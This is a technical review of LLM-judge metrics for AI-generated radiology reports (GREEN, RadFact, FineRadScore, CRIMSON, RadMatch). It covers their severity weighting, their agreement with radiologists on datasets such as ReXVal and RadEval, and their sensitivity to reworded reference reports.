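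The result therefore depends heavily on which errors the judge counts as significant. In the sample summary that Ostmeier and colleagues publish, the significant errors include a missed "chronic upper lobe scarring", which many radiologists would probably consider minor. They also include the mention of a discussion between doctors, which the judge classified as a comparison absent from the reference, even though it isn't a comparison.

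RadFact, which was released with the report-writing model MAIRA-2, checks individual statements instead of counting errors by category. According to *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits the draft and the reference report into phrases with one finding each, then decides whether each phrase follows from the other report. Precision is the share of the draft's phrases that follow from the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's phrases that follow from the draft.

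Checking in both directions separates lost detail from invented detail. If the reference says "small left pleural effusion" and the draft says "left pleural effusion", the draft's phrase follows from the reference but the reference's phrase doesn't follow from the draft, so only recall falls. If the draft adds that the fluid is loculated (trapped in pockets), precision falls instead. RadFact has no severity levels, so an unsupported pneumothorax lowers precision as much as an unsupported rib fracture.

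*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus for the fewest line-by-line corrections that would make the draft match the reference. Each correction deletes, rewrites or inserts a line, and the model labels it as not actionable, actionable but not urgent, urgent or emergent. A separate label covers made-up comparisons with earlier examinations. The prompt includes five examples from radiologists' corrections.

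The number of corrections indicates roughly how long a radiologist would need to fix the draft, and the labels indicate the possible harm to the patient. But the number also depends on how the findings are split into sentences. Adding "No focal consolidation. No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." can take three insertions, while adding the same content as a single sentence takes one.

### CRIMSON and RadMatch

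Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, give each abnormal finding a severity weight:

| Level | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Tube or line in the right place |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Wear in the spine |

The language model, GPT-5.2, uses the patient's age and the reason for the examination when it assigns a level. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected at age 75 and gets a weight of 0, but at 25 it may count as actionable and get 0.5. CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists differ so much in how many they list.

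A finding that appears in both reports earns its full weight w unless the draft gets an important detail wrong, such as the side or the size. Each such error adds 0.5 to a penalty E:

credit for a matched finding = w × w / (w + E)

score = (total credit − total weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference's findings

A perfect draft scores 1, and a draft only as useful as a template that calls everything normal scores 0. A further formula keeps negative scores above −1. If both reports are normal, the draft scores 1.

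Some consequences of the formula are hard to defend. A moderate effusion reported on the wrong side keeps half its credit (0.5/1.0), while a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side keeps two-thirds (1.0/1.5), even though a doctor who trusted that draft might put a needle into the wrong side of the chest. The pneumothorax has twice the weight of the effusion but loses only about a third more credit in absolute terms (0.33 against 0.25).

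RadMatch compares reports in three stages. A language model first extracts every finding from each report, including normal ones, and assigns each to one of four tiers adapted from the American College of Radiology's scheme: critical, urgent, notable or routine. In the second stage, it matches findings that describe the same thing, even if the reports disagree about it. RadMatch then uses fixed rules and the model to grade each match on ten attributes, such as side, severity and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management and minor otherwise.

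Corbière and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a CT scan to rule out pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The draft has five differences from the reference:

| Reference | Draft | RadMatch's decision |
|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Critical error |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | Urgent error |
| Not mentioned | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Urgent error |
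| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | Minor difference, not an error |
| Stable wear in the spine | Worsening wear in the spine | Routine error |

The main score is the number of significant errors, which are those in any tier above routine. This draft has three, of which two concern findings in the reference and one is an unsupported claim. Anyone who doubts the total can look up the findings behind it, whereas GREEN's explanations are free text not tied to particular sentences.

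RadMatch's main score gives every significant error the same weight, so missing a tension pneumothorax counts the same as missing a 7 mm gallbladder polyp. RadMatch also reports recall and precision for critical and urgent findings alone. If the reference states a critical finding firmly and the draft calls it probable, RadMatch counts a full error, the same as if the draft had omitted the finding, though most doctors would surely prefer the hedge to the omission.

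### One missed pneumothorax or three trivial errors

Suppose a reference report reads "Large right tension pneumothorax. Breathing tube, feeding tube and central line in standard position." Draft X mentions the three devices but misses the pneumothorax, and draft Y does the reverse.

If all errors count equally, X is better because it has one error and Y has three. If the missed pneumothorax has weight p and each omitted device has weight t, the totals are p for X and 3t for Y, so Y is better if p is more than 3t.

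The table applies each judge's scheme as published, assuming that the language model extracts and matches everything correctly.

| Method | Draft X | Draft Y | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal count of errors | 1 | 3 | X |
| GREEN, if the judge calls the omitted devices significant | 0.75 | 0.25 | X |
| GREEN, if the judge calls them insignificant | 0.75 | 1.00 | Y |
| RadFact, precision and recall combined as F1 | 0.86 | 0.40 | X |
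| FineRadScore | One emergent correction | One non-actionable correction | Y |
| CRIMSON | 0.43 | 0.57 | Y |
| RadMatch, significant errors | 1 | 3 | X |
| RadMatch, critical and urgent findings missed | 1 | 0 | Y |

Very few doctors would prefer draft X, but it does better on RadMatch's main count because the instructions class the position of a tube or line as notable, which is above routine. That classification makes some sense, because a misplaced breathing tube can be fatal and a doctor may want confirmation that it is in the right place.

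CRIMSON gives the more sensible answer, though not by much. It weights one missed tension pneumothorax the same as four omitted devices. With four devices in the reference, X and Y would tie at 0.50. With five, which an intensive care X-ray can easily show, X would win by 0.56 to 0.44.

Evidence can inform the choice of weights. Researchers could study how often a missed pneumothorax leads to a death, how often a nurse or doctor notices the problem first, and how long it takes to correct a trivial error. But no study can establish how many minutes of a radiologist's time are worth one avoided death, so any ratio between the weights includes a value judgement. Equal weights are also a value judgement, and a worse one than most. Giving trivial errors no weight would settle the case of X and Y, but then a draft could contain any number of them without losing points.

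### The same words in a different patient

The importance of a finding depends partly on why the doctor ordered the examination. Under Corbière and colleagues' instructions, "no pneumothorax" is critical if the patient has had an accident. If the examination is for screening, or the report gives no reason for it, the same words are routine, and omitting them is not an error. An actual pneumothorax is normally critical whatever the reason for the examination. But a small one in a patient who already has a chest tube is at most notable, because the doctors expect it.

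CRIMSON also uses the reason for the examination, but only to weigh abnormal findings. So in the pulmonary embolism example, it would not penalise the draft for failing to say whether there was a clot, although that was what the doctor wanted to know.

A metric that counts normal findings can penalize drafts for omitting ones that the reference's author simply likes to list, but a metric that ignores them won't penalize drafts for leaving the doctor's question unanswered. RadMatch counts a missing negative only when it answers a question that someone asked, which seems the best of the three options. This requires a usable statement of the question, because a vague request such as "routine follow-up" would lead the metric to treat an important negative as routine.

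An unanswered question may also do less harm than a wrong answer. If a report doesn't mention a clot, the doctor can call the radiologist, but if it wrongly says "no pulmonary embolism", the doctor may send the patient home. RadMatch labels the omission "missing" and the wrong answer "incorrect", but it gives both the same tier and counts each as one error.

### Misses against false alarms

A missed cancer can delay treatment, and an invented one can lead to a needless biopsy. Most of these metrics treat the two errors alike if the findings are equally serious, which is convenient but has no particular clinical justification. False alarms affect many people in cancer screening, where most patients are healthy, while doctors in an emergency department may accept several false alarms to avoid one miss.

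The balance affects whether an AI system looks useful at all. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 CT report-writing models with a fixed template that ignores the image and calls everything normal. Across four datasets, 38 of 41 results were worse than the template's, because the models reported more unsupported significant findings than correct ones. Some of the unsupported findings were plainly false. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the scans whose reference reports described a prostate.

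That comparison gives an unsupported claim the same weight as a miss. Suppose a reference report contains five significant findings, and a model reports two of them and invents three others. The model makes six errors (three misses and three false alarms), while the template makes five because it misses every finding. If each miss counts double, the model has nine error points and the template has ten, so the model scores better.

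Some unsupported claims may also be true findings that the reference omits. On two datasets, no model matched the template. Corbière and colleagues calculated what share of a model's unsupported claims would have to be acceptable for it to do so. The share was at least 43% on one dataset and at least 69% on the other. This is possible, given how much radiologists leave out, but such omissions would have to be very common.

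CRIMSON can penalize false alarms more than its weights suggest. If the reference is normal, a normal draft scores 1, and a draft that invents an extra rib in the neck, a finding with a weight of only 0.25, scores −0.20. A draft that misses a tension pneumothorax, when that is the only abnormality, scores 0. When scores are averaged over a test set, a model therefore loses 1.2 points on one report for the invented rib and only 1.0 for the missed pneumothorax. Comparisons between drafts for the same patient aren't affected, but the average could favour a model that is cautious about reporting findings over one that catches more emergencies.

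### Who should set the weights

So far, radiologists and language models have set the severity levels. Baharoon and colleagues developed theirs with cardiothoracic radiologists, and Corbière and colleagues had radiologists review the examples in RadMatch's prompts. For GREEN, GPT-4 received a description of the categories but decided itself whether each error was significant.

Radiologists often disagree about which errors matter. For a new test of metrics, Corbière and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrite 100 CT reports into 300 drafts and plant up to seven errors in each, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists then read each draft without knowing what the model had changed. They logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant.

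The two radiologists' total error counts ranked the drafts fairly similarly (Kendall's tau-b 0.69), but their counts of significant errors agreed much less (0.40). Part of the gap may be because significant errors were rarer, at fewer than one per reading, so a single difference of opinion could move a draft further up or down the ranking. Still, two careful radiologists can apparently find much the same errors and disagree about which ones would change a patient's care.

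Referring doctors and patients also have a stake in how errors are weighted. The referring doctor knows which statements would change the treatment, and the patient bears the consequences of a missed cancer or a needless biopsy. A hospital where a radiologist corrects every draft might reasonably give more weight to errors that are hard to spot, while one that sends some reports out unchecked should give the most weight to errors that cause immediate harm. No single set of weights will suit both hospitals, so a metric's developers should at least publish their weights and make them easy to change.

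### One score or several counts

A single weighted score has practical advantages. Leaderboards have to rank models, hospitals eventually have to choose one, and training usually requires a single number to improve. People who see only separate error counts will combine them somehow, probably less consistently than a formula would. Publishing the weights also lets critics object to a specific number, such as CRIMSON's ratio of four devices to one pneumothorax.

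However, a good average can hide rare but serious errors. A model could raise its CRIMSON score by describing tubes more thoroughly while missing slightly more emergencies. Separate counts of misses and false alarms in each severity tier would show the change and let each hospital apply its own weights without grading the reports again.

If one model makes fewer errors than another in every tier, it is better under any positive weights. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the weights, and the error counts show where it changes. Suppose that over 1,000 reports model A makes 4 critical errors and 200 lesser ones, while model B makes 2 critical errors and 260 lesser ones. B is better if a critical error counts for more than 30 lesser ones. With weights of 1 for critical errors and 0.25 for lesser ones, A is better, with 54 penalty points to B's 67.

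Reporting errors by tier makes differences between systems harder to establish statistically, because the most important errors are often the rarest. The difference between 4 critical errors and 2 could easily be chance, and a test set large enough to tell might need tens of thousands of reports. A weighted score looks more stable only because common, less serious errors dominate it. It is probably best to publish the counts by tier with their margins of error, along with a weighted score and the range of weights over which the ranking stays the same.

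## Do the metrics agree with radiologists?

To test a metric, researchers usually have radiologists compare each candidate report with its reference and count the errors, then check whether the metric ranks the candidates in the same order. They measure this agreement with Kendall's tau-b, signed here so that a positive value means the metric tends to give worse scores to reports with more errors. If there are no ties, a tau-b of 0.6 means the two rankings agree on 80% of pairs of reports, and 0.2 means they agree on 60%.

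The best recent metrics come close to the radiologists on the most widely used of these tests. They do worse on newer tests, and part of their earlier success came from longer reports containing more errors.

### Results on ReXVal

Most metrics since 2023 have relied on ReXVal, a dataset from Yu and colleagues in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports. According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 matched the radiologists better than BLEU or an F1 score on 14 labels did. A later review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, ranks RadCliQ first and RadGraph F1 ahead of the other single metrics. Ostmeier and colleagues reported similar results when they published GREEN. Their tau-b values were 0.61 for RadCliQ, 0.57 for RadGraph F1, 0.49 for BERTScore and 0.35 for BLEU. RadCliQ had an advantage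 because its developers had fitted it to these radiologists' error counts.

The correlations also depend on how the candidates were chosen. Four metrics had each picked 50 of them, and Baharoon and colleagues analysed the four groups separately. BLEU's correlation with significant errors was 0.52 among the candidates BLEU had picked, but only 0.13 among those RadGraph F1 had picked.

Newer metrics do better. RadMatch, from Corbière and colleagues, reaches 0.79 on total errors, while the radiologists' agreement with one another is 0.81.

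### Longer reports have more errors

On ReXVal, the word count of a candidate report predicts how many errors radiologists find in it almost as well as many of the metrics do. Corbière and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.59 between word count and the total errors radiologists counted, slightly higher than for RadGraph F1. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) reported a correlation with length of 0.546 in *RadRef*. A longer report contains more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong.

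This can make a poor metric look good when researchers pool reports on different patients. Suppose two candidate reports for a normal film have 0 and 1 errors, and a metric scores them 0.8 and 0.9. Two candidates for a complicated film have 4 and 5 errors, and the metric scores them 0.3 and 0.4. The metric scores the worse report higher for both films. But it correctly orders all four pairs of reports from different films, so its tau-b is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

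Schwartz and colleagues therefore compared only candidates for the same film. The table shows their results beside the pooled figures that Corbière and colleagues list. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because Schwartz and colleagues counted only false and omitted findings and may have used different versions of some metrics.

| Metric | Tau-b, all films pooled | Tau-b, same film only | Same-film pairs ranked correctly |
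|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.48 | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.40 | 73.9% |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.36 | 72.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 65.3% |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.13 | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.00 | 50.2% |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.09 | 45.1% |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so ROUGE-L and BLEU don't help identify the better of two reports on the same film. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled the films, BLEU's share of correct pairs rose from 45.1% to 70.7%. Every metric that relies on a reference improved, by 7.1 to 25.6 percentage points.

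The same-film comparison is the relevant one for choosing between AI models, because researchers test every model on the same films. A hospital deciding which of the day's drafts to check first would care more about the pooled result, though starting with the longest drafts might work nearly as well.

Schwartz and colleagues have an interest in this result, since their own metric uses no reference and does worse when films are pooled. ReXVal's candidates for any one film are also fairly close to the reference, so the metrics have to detect small differences. But Corbière and colleagues, who were promoting a reference-based metric, found a similar effect in another dataset, where RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when they compared only drafts for the same study.

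### Newer tests

Three newer datasets use drafts that language models wrote or edited, instead of other patients' reports. The table gives the average number of errors that a radiologist counted in each draft.

| Dataset | Reference reports | Drafts | Source of the drafts | Errors per draft | Share rated significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 50 chest X-ray | 200 | Reports on other patients | 1.6 | 71% |
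| RadEval expert set | 208 chest X-ray | 624 | Three report-writing models | 4.7 | 84% |
| RadPref | 100 chest X-ray | 200 | A report-writing model and a language model | 2.6 | 52% |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 100 CT | 300 | A language model that rewrote the references and planted errors | 2.6 | 29% |

Xu and colleagues built the RadEval expert set from 148 findings sections and 60 impressions, with one draft of each from CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and the CheXpert-Plus model. These drafts are typical of what metrics grade in practice, and the metrics did badly on them. GREEN did best on significant errors, with a tau-b of only 0.183. RadGraph F1, BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE were indistinguishable from chance. CheXbert F1 was slightly worse than chance, with higher scores going with more errors, possibly because very ill patients have more positive labels for a draft to match and more findings for it to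 get wrong.

Some metrics did better at tracking significant omissions. When Xu and colleagues compared drafts for the same study, tau-b with these omissions was 0.50 for CheXbert and 0.51 for SRR-BERT, which uses 55 labels. No metric reliably tracked significant false findings, wrong locations or wrong severities. A developer who chose a model by its CheXbert F1 might therefore get one that omits less but reports just as many false findings.

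For RadPref, three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two drafts for each reference report from 1 to 5 and marked the errors. Baharoon and colleagues, who built the dataset, describe the drafts as a mixture of model-written, randomly chosen, closely matching and edited reports. But Corbière and colleagues found that every pair in the released data has one draft written by MedGemma, an open medical model, and one written by GPT. If so, RadPref partly tests whether a metric can tell the two sources apart.

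In their own tests, Baharoon and colleagues found that CRIMSON agreed best with the radiologists' preferences. They also wrote 30 difficult comparisons, called RadJudge, for which three radiologists agreed on the right order. CRIMSON got all 30 right and GREEN, the next best, got 10. But these cases test principles that CRIMSON's developers built into it, such as ignoring normal findings, so its perfect score is not surprising.

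Corbière and colleagues compared metrics on all four datasets. The table gives each metric's tau-b correlation with the radiologists' error counts. The last row shows the result of a single prompt that asks RadMatch's language model, Gemma 4 31B, how many significant errors the draft contains.

| Method | ReXVal, total | RadEval, significant | RadPref, significant | BodyCT, significant | BodyCT, total |
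|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | not reported | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Single prompt | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

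RadMatch agrees with radiologists better than the earlier metrics do on every dataset, but the single prompt does about as well as RadMatch, and clearly better on total errors in CT reports. So RadMatch's three stages do not by themselves improve agreement with radiologists. They do make the count easier to check, and RadMatch is better at separating significant errors from insignificant ones. On the CT reports, its count of significant errors correlates at 0.45 with the radiologists' count of significant errors and at 0.17 with their count of insignificant ones. For the single prompt, the correlations are 0.42 and 0.46.

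### Error counts and overall ratings

The comparison between RadMatch and the earlier metrics is not entirely fair, because RadMatch counts errors, as the radiologists did, while GREEN and CRIMSON compute scores that also depend on how much the draft got right. For example, a long draft with ten correct findings and two errors gets a better GREEN score than a short one with one correct finding and one error, although it contains more errors.

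Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, show how much this matters. They tested judges on the findings sections in RadEval's expert set and on RaTE-Eval, whose test set has 444 report pairs covering nine imaging methods and 22 body regions. For RaTE-Eval, experts rated each candidate report overall from 0 to 5 instead of counting errors. The table gives tau-b with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

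| Method | RadEval, error counts | RaTE-Eval, overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN score | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GREEN's errors added up | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| RadFact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The first two rows use the same judgements from the same model. Adding up the errors works much better when the experts counted errors, but much worse when they gave an overall rating. Corbière and colleagues describe RadMatch's 0.52 on RadEval as more than twice the best earlier result, but GREEN's error count seems to match it when a newer model does the counting. A severity-weighted total of CRIMSON's errors also seems to match RadMatch on ReXVal. Its correlation with significant errors ranges from 0.77 to 0.80 across the four groups of candidates, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 for RadMatch.

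VERT is Bologna and colleagues' own method. Its prompt has the judge give GREEN's error counts and then an overall accuracy score, without a formula. Bologna and colleagues chose this prompt on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. With GPT-4.1 mini, VERT scored higher than GREEN on RaTE-Eval (0.494 to 0.407) and on RadEval (0.358 to 0.323), though the RadEval lead is less certain.

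Agreement also varied by type of scan. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, VERT's tau-b was 0.65 for spine reports and 0.36 for CT angiography, which images blood vessels. More reasoning often lowered judges' agreement with radiologists. When Claude Opus 4.6 used GREEN's prompt, its agreement fell from 0.449 at low reasoning effort to 0.200 at high. Bologna and colleagues also trained a smaller model on RaTE-Eval's ratings. Its agreement was 0.578 on new reports from that dataset but only 0.185 on RadEval, so it may have learned how those experts used their scale.

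A judge can rank reports well and still miscount their errors, because tau-b depends only on the order. Most of the judges that Bologna and colleagues tested counted too many errors when radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when radiologists had found more. When GPT-4.1 deleted two or three findings from a report, the judges usually undercounted the omissions.

The choice of judge also changes the error count. RadMatch has a tau-b of 0.79 on ReXVal with either Gemma 4 31B or GPT-4.1 as the judge, but it finds 1.46 errors per report with Gemma and 1.62 with GPT-4.1. If two papers used different judges, a difference of that size between their models could come from the judges alone.

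### Radiologists disagree about which errors matter

On MetricEval-BodyCT, radiologists agreed much less on significant errors (0.40) than on total errors (0.69), and they rated only 29% of errors significant, although every planted error was meant to be. They seem to have read carefully, since their total counts correlated with the number of planted errors (tau-b 0.70), and in 32 readings of drafts with no planted errors they logged only three errors, none of them significant. So they could find the errors, but they often disagreed about how serious the errors were and often rated them less serious than intended.

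Most of the logged errors (57%) were invented findings, and the radiologists considered 71% of these insignificant. They may be right, since an invented kidney cyst would often not affect the patient's care. But they judged from the reports alone, and nobody followed patients to check. A metric trained on the planned labels would be much stricter than these radiologists, and one trained on a single radiologist's labels would partly learn that person's threshold for calling an error significant.

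Radiologists sometimes agree more closely. RadPref's three radiologists reached an agreement of 0.77 on significant errors, with the help of labels such as "urgent" and "actionable". Chest X-ray reports are also shorter than CT reports, and the two drafts for each patient may have differed more obviously in quality, both of which would make agreement easier.

In an audit of RadMatch, radiologists also disagreed with it mainly about which errors were significant. Three radiologists each reviewed its decisions on 20 of 60 studies, most of them CT scans. They accepted 98.5% of its decisions about which findings matched and 93.6% of the errors it counted. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch called significant, they kept 75 as significant, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected four altogether. They also upgraded ten others to significant and added three that RadMatch had not recorded. RadMatch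 therefore tends to overstate how serious errors are, most often in abdominal CT, where the radiologists kept 43 of its 61 significant errors as significant.

The acceptance rates are probably too high, because the radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before giving their own. Second readers of CT scans likewise report far fewer major discrepancies when they know what the first report contains. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, so a different reviewer might have kept more or fewer than 75.

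### What it means to match the experts

RadMatch's tau-b for significant errors in CT reports is 0.45, slightly higher than the radiologists' 0.40 with each other, but this does not mean that it judges significance better than they do. Suppose each radiologist's count combines a judgement they all share with some personal variation. If a perfect measure of the shared judgement has an ordinary correlation of r with each radiologist, two radiologists correlate with each other at only r × r, because both counts contain personal variation. If they correlate at 0.40, the perfect measure would correlate with each of them at √0.40, or about 0.63. Tau-b follows this rule only roughly, but a metric can clearly score higher than the radiologists' agreement with each other.

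A more basic limit is that the radiologists in all four tests compared each draft with a reference report, not with the image. If the reference misses a lung nodule and the draft reports it, a radiologist following the instructions records a false finding. A good metric does the same, so the two agree even though the draft is correct. If both the reference and the draft miss the nodule, neither the radiologist nor the metric counts an error.

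A metric with a perfect tau-b would therefore be an excellent substitute for a radiologist who compares two texts. It would save a lot of work, but every mistake in the reference would still carry over into its scores.

### A report that ignores the scan

Corbière and colleagues compared chest X-ray and CT models with a fixed "normal" template, which they built for each dataset from common normal reports or sentences in the training data. On MIMIC-CXR, the template has 2.53 significant errors per report. Three chest X-ray models do better (CheXagent-2 with 2.08, CheXOne with 2.27 and MAIRA-2 with 2.28), and the other seven do worse. Across three chest X-ray datasets, six of 30 model results are better than the template's.

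Only two of 41 CT results are better than the template's, both on the chest dataset CT-RATE. NV-Reason-CT makes 1.67 significant errors per report there and nnFoundationViT makes 1.91, compared with 2.11 for the template. A blank page would do about as well as the template on all four CT datasets. The models do worse because they find at most 38% of the significant findings in the references and add between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported ones per report.

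The CT result changes if unsupported claims count for less than missed findings. If they count half as much, seven of the 41 results beat the template, and if they count a quarter as much, 13 do. A radiologist who can delete a false sentence in seconds might reasonably prefer one of those models, but the comparison does not measure how long a draft takes to correct.

The comparison with the template also depends on RadMatch assuming that a patient does not have an abnormality if the reference doesn't mention it. The best models on two datasets would match the template if 43% and 69% of their unsupported claims were acceptable. But if those claims were true findings that the radiologist left out, the template would have missed them too, so only about 22% and 35% would need to be acceptable. Those shares are more plausible, given how often radiologists omit findings. The comparison is therefore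 less certain for these two models than it appears from the raw counts, though most of the other models are further behind.

Most of CT-CHAT's claims of atelectasis seem to come from how common the finding is in reports, not from the patient's scan. CT-CHAT reports atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE scans whose references mention it and in 49% of those whose references do not. Omissions by radiologists cannot fully explain such a small difference. Even if radiologists often leave atelectasis out, a model that could detect it should report it much more often when the reference mentions it. NV-Reason-CT does, reporting it in 47% of scans whose references mention it and 11% of those whose references do not.

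## Experiments that alter the reports or train on the scores

A correlation with radiologists' error counts shows how well a metric ranks drafts, but not why a particular draft scored badly. Researchers can find out by changing one feature of a report and scoring it again. Some have changed only the wording to see whether the score stays the same, and others have planted errors to see whether it falls. Using a metric to train a report-writing model is a harder test, because the model will tend towards anything that raises the score.

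### The same findings in other words

Jeong and colleagues tested whether a draft's score depends on the reporting practice of the radiologist who wrote the reference. They had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite reference reports in 12 ways that cover their four categories of difference: organisation, completeness, granularity and language. The rewrites were meant to leave the clinical content unchanged. One replaced measurements with words such as "moderate", and another implied negatives with phrases such as "pleural spaces are clear" instead of stating them.

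The method, called REREF, uses o3 as both generator and verifier. The generator writes the new version of the report. The verifier compares it with the original and rejects it if the diagnosis or the implied treatment has changed, or if the requested change is missing. REREF stops after five failed attempts at a rewrite. Some rewrites are impossible, such as adding measurements to a report that has none, because o3 would have to invent them.

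A model that checks its own work may miss its mistakes, so 13 radiologists reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. Two radiologists judged each pair, and a third and if necessary a fourth settled disagreements. They judged 89.4% of the pairs equivalent and found minor discrepancies in 9.4%. The other 1.2% (six pairs) had major discrepancies, which could change a doctor's decision. In 92.7% of pairs, the radiologists rated the rewritten report at least as realistic as the original.

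The first two radiologists agreed on whether a pair was equivalent only 68.5% of the time, even though they were comparing texts, not interpreting images. Some examples in o3's instructions suggest why this is hard to judge. One lists "Visualized upper abdomen is normal" as another way of saying "No evidence of intraabdominal free air". A surgeon worried about a perforated bowel would probably want the more specific statement, so a metric that treats the two as different has some justification.

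### From 0.833 to 0

Jeong and colleagues scored findings sections from nine models on four chest X-ray datasets, first against the original references and then against each rewrite. For each of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, they calculated how much the average score changed, then divided that change by the metric's standard deviation across all 36.

The table shows how much these movements varied, measured by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). A range near 0 means that a rewrite moved most scores by about the same amount, so the ranking would probably not change much.

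| Metric | Average over the rewrites | Largest for any rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| RaTEScore | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |

CRIMSON is the most stable metric, partly because it ignores normal findings. Its scores still changed when o3 condensed the normal findings or moved content between sections. Moving content had an effect partly because the researchers scored only the findings section, so anything o3 moved to the impression disappeared from the reference.

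Rewording the reference report for one X-ray lowered a draft's GREEN score from 0.833 to 0, even though radiologists had confirmed that the two versions were equivalent. The original reference mentioned a stable granuloma (a small, usually harmless scar) in the left lung and listed several normal findings. The draft, from CheXagent, missed the granuloma but correctly reported no other abnormality around the lungs. Its original score of 0.833 corresponds to five matched findings and one significant error. When o3 condensed the reference's normal findings into a summary, GREEN no longer matched any of them to the draft.

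Neither score describes the draft well. The first is mostly credit for statements of normal findings, and the second includes no credit for correctly ruling out disease. This is an extreme case, and GREEN's average scores changed far less.

### Rankings that change with the wording

Changes in wording can also affect which model ranks first. On MIMIC-CXR, with RadCliQ-v1 as the metric and the original references, Libra ranked first and CheXOne third. When o3 condensed the normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. CheXOne was significantly ahead of Libra in six of the 12 rewrites and significantly behind in two, and the other four were statistical ties. When o3 could not rewrite a report as requested, Jeong and colleagues kept that report's original score, so the full effect of some rewrites may be larger.

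A model can score better simply by using the same vocabulary as the reference. On another dataset, ReXGradient, one rewrite of the reference reports replaced separate mentions of the heart and the mediastinum with the single word "cardiomediastinal", while the models' reports stayed the same. The RadCliQ-v1 score improved by 0.07 for MedVersa, which already used that word in 59.6% of its reports, and worsened by 0.13 for MedGemma, which used it in 0.7%.

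These results matter for *ReXrank*, which uses RadCliQ-v1 as its main metric and has one reference report per study. Of the clinical metrics that Jeong and colleagues tested, RadCliQ-v1 typically reversed the order of the most pairs of models when the wording changed. *ReXrank*'s confidence intervals reflect only the variation between studies, not how the ranking might change if the references followed a different reporting practice. The leaderboard uses four datasets with different writing styles. In its 2024 results, MedVersa had the best score on MIMIC-CXR and ReXGradient but came fourth on CheXpert Plus. The datasets also contain different patients, so it is hard to say how much of that drop came from style.

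Jeong and colleagues recommend that general comparisons between models score drafts against several equivalent references and report how much the scores and rankings vary. For a hospital choosing a model for its own use, they instead recommend references that follow the hospital's conventions, since its doctors may value a familiar format. Both recommendations seem sensible. A model's lead is a poor reason to prefer it if the lead disappears when "heart size and mediastinal contours" is reworded as "cardiomediastinal silhouette".

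### Six hospitals and one house style

*ReXamine-Global* tested whether real differences in style between hospitals affect metric scores. It used 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 each from hospitals in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then changed a few lines to introduce errors. The altered report stood in for an AI draft, and seven metrics scored it against both the hospital's original report and the restyled one. The draft's errors should be the same in both comparisons, so each metric should give it the same score both times.

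Six of the seven metrics gave significantly better scores against the restyled references at every hospital. The exception was FineRadScore, with GPT-4 as the judge. Average BLEU-2, for instance, rose from between 0.13 and 0.25 to around 0.7. The contrast is somewhat artificial, because GPT-4 had instructions to leave most lines of the restyled report unchanged, and few real drafts would overlap with a reference that closely.

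FineRadScore also agreed best with two physicians who counted the errors. Its rank correlation with their counts ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 across the hospitals with the original references, and from 0.52 to 0.78 with the restyled ones. Every other metric had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals. With only 40 reports per hospital, many of these small negative values could be due to chance, though BLEU-2's −0.48 in Australia is less likely to be. FineRadScore may have had an advantage because GPT-4 had also planted the errors.

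Restyling the references improved FineRadScore's correlation at five of the six hospitals. Converting drafts and references to a common style before scoring might therefore help, as long as the conversion doesn't add or remove findings. A clinical expert checked only ten of the 240 restyled reports for such changes.

### Stable scores can still be wrong

Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, ran similar tests on chest CT reports. They had a Llama language model rephrase drafts from seven report-writing models. Scores on word-based metrics fell by up to 49%, and RadGraph F1 changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on which model wrote the draft. GREEN and CRG (a label-based metric designed for CT) were the most stable.

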